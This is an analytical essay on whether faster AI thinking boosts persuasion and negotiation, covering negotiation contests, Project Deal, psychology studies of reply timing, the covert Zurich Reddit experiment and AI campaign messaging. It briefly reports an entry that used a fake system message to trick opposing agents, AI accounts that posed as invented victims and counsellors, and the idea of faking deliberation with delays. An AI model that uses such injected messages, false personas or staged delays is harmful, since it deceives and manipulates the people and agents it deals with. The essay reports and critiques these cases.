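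The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned before it replied. Before each of nearly 400 negotiations, it followed instructions to work through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep this reasoning hidden. It ranked in the top 1 per cent for creating value and second for the impression it left on its opponents.

This is some evidence that thinking first helps, but it comes from one entry among hundreds. NegoMate's checklist came from negotiation textbooks, and nobody tested the same checklist with less reasoning, or the same amount of reasoning without the checklist. Another strong entry used a fake system message to trick opponents into revealing their offers, which took cunning from its designer but little thought during the negotiation.

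### A stronger model in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what people gain from having a better AI negotiator. The company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded the employees' belongings without further human involvement. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

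Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of that. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

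People didn't seem to notice a difference between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These price differences don't measure the value of longer thinking, because Opus is a larger model with different training and may have estimated a used bike's value more accurately. When the two models sold the same lab-grown ruby, Opus opened at $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku opened at $40 and accepted $35. Much of that gap came from the difference in opening prices. Smaller models also usually run faster, so the people who got worse deals may well have had the faster negotiator.

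Other studies of model strength give mixed results. In simulated shopping, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 per cent more, according to Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*. Liang and Xu found that the most capable Qwen model was good at reaching valuable deals, but kept just 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' leading models.

### The most that perfect play could win

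In the piano sale, the buyer walks away from any price above $1,140, so even a perfect seller can't gain more than $300. A seller who remembers the van and splits the surplus evenly gets $150, so unlimited thought could at most double that. A seller who won 60.3 per cent of the surplus, as GPT-5 did against the students, would get $181. A seller who forgot the van and split the remaining surplus evenly would get $100, and unlimited thought could at most triple that.

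To get all $300, the seller would also have to know the buyer's limit. Suppose the seller knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $840 to $1,440. If the seller names a final price *p* in that range, the average gain is

(*p* − 840) × (1,440 − *p*)/600.

In this example, the best price is $1,140, which half of such buyers accept, for an average gain of $150. Any price from $1,065 to $1,215 brings an average gain within $10 of that, so a rough guess does nearly as well as an exact calculation. If buyers reveal nothing and never make mistakes, a more elaborate series of offers wouldn't raise the average. But a seller who knew each buyer's limit would average $300, twice as much.

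A fast machine could also look for other buyers. If one offers $1,050 with delivery, the seller no longer has to accept less from the first. Splitting the remaining $90 evenly with the first buyer gives a price of $1,095 and a gain of $255 instead of $150. If the machine finds a buyer willing to pay $1,300, the most the seller can gain rises to $460. The seller can get these gains by holding more conversations at once, without thinking any harder in each one.

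The limit also depends on the other side knowing when to walk away. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time, while the strongest group never did. Stanford HAI describes an AI agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. People can misjudge their limits too, and a seller might persuade the buyer that the piano is worth $1,300 or that no other piano is for sale. Extra thought could then gain the seller more than $300 while the buyer believed the claim.

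## Quick and slow communicators in psychological studies

A buyer who waits a minute for an answer about the piano may draw conclusions from the delay. Thinking speed can therefore affect a person's influence through the impression it makes as well as the quality of the answer. Psychologists have looked for such effects by comparing quick and slow people, and quick and slow replies.

### Mental speed and charisma

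The psychologist William von Hippel and his colleagues recruited groups of friends for two studies. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *A Quick Wit and a Silver Tongue*, 199 students took an intelligence test and then answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were, and the faster students got higher ratings. The second study, with 218 students, added timed visual tasks and found the same. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, the link remained after the researchers allowed for general intelligence and personality.

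None of these accounts gives the size of the link. In samples like these, a correlation of about 0.14 would be statistically significant but would explain only 2 per cent of the differences in charisma. Part of the link may also come from how charisma was measured, because "quick-witted" was one of the three traits that friends rated.

A correlation also can't show that speed makes people charismatic. Confident people might answer test questions faster and make a better impression. People who joke with their friends a lot may become quicker through practice. The raters already liked the people they rated, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything.

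Speed didn't predict how well people handled conflict or read other people's feelings, though von Hippel had expected it to. The second study included more questions about social skills but still found no link. Those skills seem closer than humor to what a persuader or negotiator needs.

In Harvard Business Review's *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*, von Hippel suggests that quick people impress others because they can see several interpretations of a remark at once and pick an unexpected one. If he is right, a machine that drafts twenty replies while a person thinks of one should do well. But his tests measured how fast people found a single answer, not how many they considered.

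### The gap before a reply

*Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether it matters when people leave slightly more or less than the usual 200 milliseconds before replying. The researchers recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 people, most of whom hadn't met before. Afterwards, the participants watched the recordings and rated how connected they had felt at each moment.

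People felt more connected to partners who replied faster on average, with a strong correlation of about 0.63. Within a single conversation, however, they felt only slightly more connected at moments when replies came faster. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from other qualities of fast repliers, such as being attentive or lively.

Templeton and colleagues then tested timing alone. They took clips from six of the conversations, cut every gap to a fifth of its length or doubled it, and played the clips to 450 people. Listeners thought the speakers were more connected in the fast versions, and a second sample agreed. But the listeners were overhearing the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that a faster reply changes how the person receiving it feels.

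A fast reply may be a sign of good listening, because people can only answer that quickly if they have predicted what the other person will say. In line with this, *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that people who showed more signs of listening also replied somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues call the gap between turns an honest signal because it is too short for people to control consciously. A machine's gap wouldn't be an honest signal, because developers can set its length. But a machine can do little thinking in such a short gap, so it would have to plan ahead, as people do, to give a considered reply that quickly.

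The effect of longer gaps depends on the relationship. The same team's *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (2023) looked at silences of more than two seconds. Strangers felt less connected as they entered such a silence, while friends felt more connected, and friends' silences more often contained laughter. Pauses that would be awkward in a first conversation with a chatbot might therefore be fine after a year of talking to it every day, but the study included only people.

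### Speech rate and the chance to argue back

Talking speed measures how quickly someone delivers words, not how quickly they think. Studies of its effect on persuasion have long had conflicting results, perhaps because the effect depends on the listener. *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011) describes a 1991 experiment in which Stephen Smith and David Shaffer played students arguments for or against keeping the legal drinking age at 21. Fast speech worked best on students who disagreed with the message and worst on those who agreed.

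One explanation is that fast speech leaves people less time for their own thoughts, so opponents think of fewer objections and supporters think of fewer reasons to agree. In a later experiment, Smith and Shaffer compared speech at 180 and 220 words per minute and found that listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments at the faster speed.

Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, thought earlier studies had missed part of the pattern by comparing only one or two speeds. They digitally changed the speed of a talk in favour of lower student fees in return for part-time work at the university. Some students heard strong arguments, such as smaller classes, and others heard weak ones, such as a better-looking campus.

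In the first experiment, the advantage of strong arguments grew when the speed rose from 113 to 148 words per minute, then shrank at 192 and 197. The speaker seemed most confident at 192 words per minute, rated 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 at 197. Five extra words per minute are unlikely to have caused that drop, so chance or something else about the recordings may be responsible.

Guyer and colleagues combined six experiments with 3,958 people and again found that strong arguments gained most at moderate speeds. The evidence was fairly weak even with so many participants, and they had originally predicted a straight-line effect for one of the two main experiments. They had much clearer evidence that people feel less able to follow a talk once it is faster than normal.

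Talking fast may therefore make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The results may not apply to text, because readers set their own pace. However, long, rapid messages from an AI could also leave people less time to object.

### Trust in slow thinkers

People seem to prefer slowness when they want help with a hard problem. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 11 studies in which people read short descriptions of someone solving complex problems. Some solvers followed their intuition, and others spent a lot of time and effort. The descriptions also gave the solvers' past accuracy as high or low, or left it out.

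Participants thought the slow reasoners were smarter, and were more willing to follow their advice, even when the intuitive reasoners were just as accurate. In the first seven studies, the difference ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 standard deviations and was largest when participants knew nothing about the reasoners' accuracy. It remained when participants read that both reasoners had scored 95 per cent, and when they read that the intuitive one didn't need much time. The preference also appeared in France and India. In two further studies, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated the descriptions in much the same way.

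In one study, people could win £1 by betting on which of two accurate reasoners would solve a new problem. About 77 per cent chose the slow one and 22 per cent the intuitive one. The study described both only as having very high accuracy, without giving numbers, so some people may have assumed the slow one was a little more reliable.

The participants judged strangers from written descriptions. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, points out that repeated experience with a successful intuitive thinker might change people's minds. De Neys and Raoelison also expect the preference for deliberate thinkers to disappear when the question is trivial or personal. Someone who needs a long time to add five and five doesn't seem clever, and a long pause before answering "Do you love me?" may suggest doubt.

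### Matching the delay to the question

In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues tested how the right amount of thinking depends on the difficulty of a choice. In their third study, 347 people believed they were connected online to a participant called Mark, who was choosing between two microwaves. The microwaves differed only in colour in the easy version, while each had a different list of features in the difficult one. Participants waited either 15 or 90 seconds for Mark's choice, which was always the same microwave, then rated from 1 to 7 how open they would be to his advice.

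| Choice | After 15 seconds | After 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.38 | 3.91 |
| Difficult | 3.57 | 4.27 |

Waiting longer made Mark roughly half a standard deviation more influential on the difficult choice and a third of a standard deviation less influential on the easy one. Two earlier studies by the same team, which described how much thought someone had put into a decision, found the same pattern. The evidence on how much people would pay was weaker. In the first study, people would pay more for a microwave if the buyer had thought about it for a suitable time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either the easy or the difficult choice alone.

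Rapport and trust therefore conflict less than they seem to. Rapport depends on gaps of up to a few seconds, while the waits that made Mark's difficult choice more convincing were much longer. A financial adviser can say "let me think about that" at once and then take a minute. The conflict is harder to avoid when people disagree about whether a question is difficult. A customer who thinks a refund request is simple may interpret a long pause as reluctance, even if the adviser is checking the rules.

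An AI system can choose its delay and its amount of thinking separately. For example, it could finish thinking in two seconds and hold the answer back for 90 seconds. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human and AI advisers could win undeserved trust by making their advice look deliberate. It is uncertain whether a delay alone would win an AI this trust, since people may just think the connection is slow. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that people typically want fast replies from customer-service chatbots, but moderate delays may make companion chatbots seem more human.

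The table shows how many reasoning tokens fit into different delays, ignoring the fixed time for transmission and for reading the conversation.

| Delay | At 75 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 15 | 150 |
| 2 seconds | 150 | 1,500 |
| 15 seconds | 1,125 | 11,250 |
| 90 seconds | 6,750 | 67,500 |

The faster model can do as much reasoning in a two-second pause as the slower one does in 20 seconds, so it can choose the delay that suits the listener and still do the reasoning most replies need. People can't do this, and Meyer notes that answering as quickly as they usually do makes their speech less fluent and less well formed.

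### First answers and second thoughts

Slow answers may only seem better than quick ones. To measure how much reconsidering helps, psychologists ask people to answer a question under a tight deadline, often while memorising a pattern, and then to answer it again with no time limit. Because each person answers the same question twice, this method avoids the main problem with chess decision times, which is that players spend longer on harder positions.

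Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. De Neys and Raoelison say earlier research suggests that the most accurate reasoners often get such problems right at once, and that ability predicts a good first answer better than it predicts correcting a bad one. Slow thinking therefore doesn't seem to be what makes people good at these problems. Expert chess players also owe much of their skill to recognising good moves quickly.

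De Neys and Raoelison also used this method to test whether people need to think before they prefer slow reasoners. In the strictest version, people had 5.5 seconds to give their first rating while remembering where five crosses were in a grid. When they knew nothing about the reasoners' accuracy, they rated the slow reasoner 1.9 points higher than the fast one on an 11-point scale at first, and 2.8 points higher after reconsidering. Reconsidering strengthened the preference, but this doesn't show that it improved anyone's judgement, because these ratings have no right answer.

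Reflection can even make judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't. People may give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. Language models that reasoned their way to an overly literal reading of "some" made a similar mistake.

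In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues popularized the idea of *unconscious thought*, that people make complex choices better after being distracted than after thinking carefully. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a large replication published in 2015.

*Time Is Money* found in its first study that deliberation led to better financial decisions. In two others, people played a debt-management game repeatedly, and those who relied on intuition improved more with experience than those who deliberated. Someone who makes the same kind of choice many times may therefore learn more from the results than from analysing each choice, but persuaders rarely get results as clear as those in the game.

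### How far human differences can be extrapolated

The differences in speed between people are tiny compared with those between people and machines. Von Hippel says the fast thinkers in his studies could name a gem in 400 milliseconds, while the slow ones took more than 900. That is a little over one doubling of speed, whereas a thousandfold advantage is ten. Even if the first doubling makes people more charismatic, the studies can't show what the other nine would do.

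Quick people may also differ from slow ones in more than speed. For example, their knowledge may be easier to recall. Running the same language model on faster hardware changes only its speed, so a better comparison would be the same person with more time to think, which the charisma studies didn't test.

Replying sooner and talking faster help only up to a point. A reply that comes much sooner than 200 milliseconds after the other person finishes will often interrupt them, and people struggle to follow speech that is much faster than normal. So a machine a thousand times faster than a person can't benefit a thousand times more from replying sooner or talking faster. It can use the rest of its speed only to think and prepare before it speaks, and charisma ratings provide little evidence of how much that would help.

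## Evidence from outside the laboratory

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to talk, and researchers usually pay them. If fast-thinking systems have unusual influence, it should also show among people who can scroll past a message or put the phone down. So far there is one striking field experiment, while political campaigns have spent a lot of money with little visible result.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

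Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in OpenAI's persuasion tests. People who post an opinion there can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed 478, after discarding those that had since disappeared.

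| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The version with profiles had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the forum's "experts", frequent commenters who had earned at least 30 deltas.

Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study and a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. Yet the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After the researchers revealed the experiment, there was an outcry and they dropped their plans to publish it.

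The loss of more than half the posts could have distorted the results, for instance if people who kept their posts up were more open-minded. But if we count every missing post as a failure, and assume the three versions had about the same number of posts, AI still succeeded about 7 per cent of the time. The comparison with people is a bigger problem, because the 3 per cent includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even those who thought about it for only half a minute. Some of AI's success may also have come from the invented life stories, which an honest commenter couldn't use.

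The system wrote 16 drafts of each comment, had another model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after an average delay of about 15 minutes. A person could write a decent comment in that time. The AI's lead also remained when the researchers controlled for how soon each comment appeared, so replying sooner doesn't explain it. The extra drafts may have helped, but all three versions of the system used them, and one did only half as well as the others. No version posted its first draft, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the extra drafts added. The profiles, which another model inferred from each poster's last 100 posts and comments, made a difference no larger than chance could explain.

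People on r/ChangeMyView are unpaid, but they have asked strangers to argue with them. The experiment therefore says little about people who haven't.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI had beaten champion debaters in experiments, and several writers were asking why it seemed to have so little effect elsewhere. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks first at that year's American midterm elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if their ads had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about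 four points in key races.

Campaign chatbots didn't do much better, by Tadepalli's account. One campaign found that 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters texted. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations gained a real audience, and many covert campaigns of this kind had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

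Linch Zhang, of the research organisation Forethought, reached a milder conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). Zhang uses four levels: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best people in the world, and superhuman. Zhang places current AI somewhere between the first two. The rating covers persuasion in a very broad sense, which includes building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and founding new religions. A system could therefore beat debaters at changing opinions in a 14-minute chat and still rate below the median professional. Zhang gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, but is only moderately confident.

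Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results, including an average shift of about 10 points in the largest study. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He also quotes an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, so chatbots may be a cheaper way to persuade people once they are listening.

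### Seventy-three people out of 8,253

The best-known figure in this debate is that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, even for a dollar. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is the source of both this figure and Simon's cost estimate. The Chinese news site Huxiu repeated the figure in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a summary of a feature in *Science*.

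An advertisement on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot and reached 8,253 users. Of the resulting conversations, 102 had at least one message from the user, and 73 (0.9 per cent of those who saw the ad) had at least two. Most of the other users saw the ad while looking at something else, rather than considering the offer and refusing it, and many ordinary online ads get about one click per hundred views. The figure therefore measures how well one ad worked, and a friend's request or a chatbot that people already use might do much better.

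Chen and colleagues also tried recruiting people through an ad that offered no payment and through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. To estimate the cost of persuading one person, they divided the cost of each conversation by the share of people they expected it to persuade permanently, which was 5 per cent based on their survey experiments. For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading people with unskippable YouTube ads. The last row of the table is a recalculation.

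| Method | Cost per person reached | Share won over | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube ad at 1% of its experimental effect | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| YouTube ad at 14% of its experimental effect | $0.05 | 0.7% | $7 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues treated the two differently. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. They acknowledge this difference. With the median answer, the video costs about a seventh as much per vote as the cheapest chatbot.

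They also estimated that if the ad offering $1 reached 130 million American adults and worked as well as in the test, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would double the number of votes, but so would an ad that drew 1.8 per cent of viewers into a conversation instead of 0.9. Faster thinking could help make the chatbot more persuasive, but the share of viewers who start a conversation depends mostly on what happens before the chatbot says anything.

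### How much the missing effect proves

Election results are a poor way to detect persuasion. At $100 per vote, $187 million would buy 1.9 million votes, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 110 million cast in the 2022 midterms. AI-generated ads could have worked as well as ordinary ones without anyone noticing, because a bad year for the party or a mistaken turnout forecast can easily make results differ from expectations by more than that. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, mentions that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, but we don't know what his margin would have been without the deepfakes.

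The ads are also almost no evidence about fast thinking. A finished video is the same for everybody and can't answer an objection, so AI saves production costs but has no chance to reason about the viewer. Tadepalli's evidence on texting is more relevant. His evidence on influence operations has a different weakness, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those that nobody notices may be more effective. Still, if AI could change minds on a large scale against people's wishes, someone would probably have found clearer signs of it by now.

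Another reply is that people haven't used the models well. Zhang points out that GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile of human writers in OpenAI's tests, while the Zurich accounts reached the 98th, and takes the gap as a hint that ordinary tests miss much of what a model can do. But the Zurich team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and it compared the AI's average success rate with the averages of individual users, whereas OpenAI compared single replies. Averages vary less than single replies, so the same lead over a typical person produces a higher percentile.

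Campaign texting is a clearer case of under-use. In experiments, AI did best with fact-filled messages of about 300 words. But the head of Convos, which sells AI texting to campaigns, advises clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Nobody has shown that longer texts would work better on a phone, where people may delete them.

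Campaigns also started using AI only recently. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of users, including Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Growing sales don't show that the product works, though. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. They may be right, but people whose expensive product has just failed have a reason to say so.

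### What a fast thinker still has to wait for

A chatbot can persuade only the people who reply, and in political texting its skill usually can't affect how many do. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and AI takes over only if the voter answers. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells such chatbots, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. One voter in Cleveland, who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed", so a campaign would gain little by using extra speed to send her more.

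Reaching people is much easier for a chatbot they choose to consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Whoever controls a popular assistant doesn't need to buy an ad to start a conversation, although users who noticed it pushing a candidate might leave. This access comes from controlling the service, so a slower assistant with the same users would have it too.

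Trust also takes time to build. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people get to know them and form one-sided attachments to them, but they tested only single conversations. Someone who wants to see whether an adviser's tips turn out well over a year has to wait a year, however quickly the adviser thinks. A fast system can build many such relationships at the same time, but it can't make any of them develop faster.

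Feedback may be the most stubborn limit. Suppose a campaign wants to know which of two messages wins more votes, and the true difference is one percentage point. If about half the voters support the candidate, a standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed per message is

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 40,000.

Detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes 80,000 people, 40,000 for each message. At a reply rate of 1.7 per cent, the campaign would have to text 4.7 million voters and then find out how those who replied had voted. A five-point difference would take only 3,200 people, but two decent messages rarely differ that much. A machine can think of a hundred more messages in a minute, but testing each one takes another 40,000 people. And because most of the effect in experiments fades within months, a campaign that wants a lasting change has to wait months to find out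 whether it achieved one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* is more optimistic about what a machine could learn. It argues that many persuasion strategies work only after a lot of refinement, that people never have enough data or time to do it, and that AI with access to millions of conversations would have enough of both. This is plausible for reactions within the conversation, such as whether someone keeps replying. It is less plausible for votes or lasting beliefs, which aren't recorded in the conversation, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of what decides those may be unpredictable anyway.

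### What speed does make easier

Speed does help a campaign hold more conversations. If each of Vector Political's roughly 25,000 conversations took ten replies, and a volunteer needed 95 seconds per reply, as the debaters did in the laboratory, one person would need about 6,600 hours, more than three years of full-time work. AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, and at the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, all 25,000 would cost $1,250. A campaign with several hundred volunteers could do the same work in a few days, so AI mostly saves money and organising effort here. A small campaign might not be able to hold the conversations without it.

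Faster thinking also allows more preparation for each reply. The Zurich system read a hundred posts and comments by one stranger and drafted 16 replies, which few people would do for a single comment on Reddit. Convos promises an answer within 30 seconds, time for about 2,250 tokens of reasoning at 75 tokens per second. That is plenty to look up a candidate's tax plan or work out what a voter is worried about. It is unclear how much more a campaign would gain from ten times as many tokens, since no campaign has reported comparing the two amounts.

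### Where being first is everything

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and a small lead in speed can be worth a lot of money. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same index of 500 large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund traded in New York. When the price moves in one city, the price in the other is briefly out of date. The first trader to react can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference.

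The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition made traders faster, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate that the opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year. They also describe a new cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

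To win the money, a trader's program has to do little more than a subtraction. Traders can think hard about their programs beforehand, but once the price moves, more thinking only makes them late. Suppose one trader reacts in 7.0 milliseconds and another in 7.1, and the opportunity is worth $100. The first gets $100 and the second gets nothing. The first still gets $100 if both become ten times faster, or if it alone becomes a thousand times faster. Extra speed earns a trader nothing until it puts them ahead, when it earns them the whole prize. Any further speed adds nothing until a rival catches up. This differs from the two invented chess players, whose strength rose with every doubling of their own thinking time.

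A language model would be far too slow to compete in this race. The fastest ones take more than 400 milliseconds to begin a reply, long enough for more than fifty such opportunities to pass one after another.

The advantage of speed also depends on the rules of the market. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose collecting them and holding an auction every tenth of a second instead. A trader a tenth of a millisecond faster than a rival would then benefit only when news broke in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is one-thousandth of the time. Otherwise, both traders would get their orders in before the auction and have to compete on price.

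A piano seller can change the rules in the same way. If she takes the first acceptable offer, a buyer's AI agent that replies in two seconds will beat one that thinks for a minute. If she says she will read all the offers in the evening, both agents have the whole day to work out what to offer.
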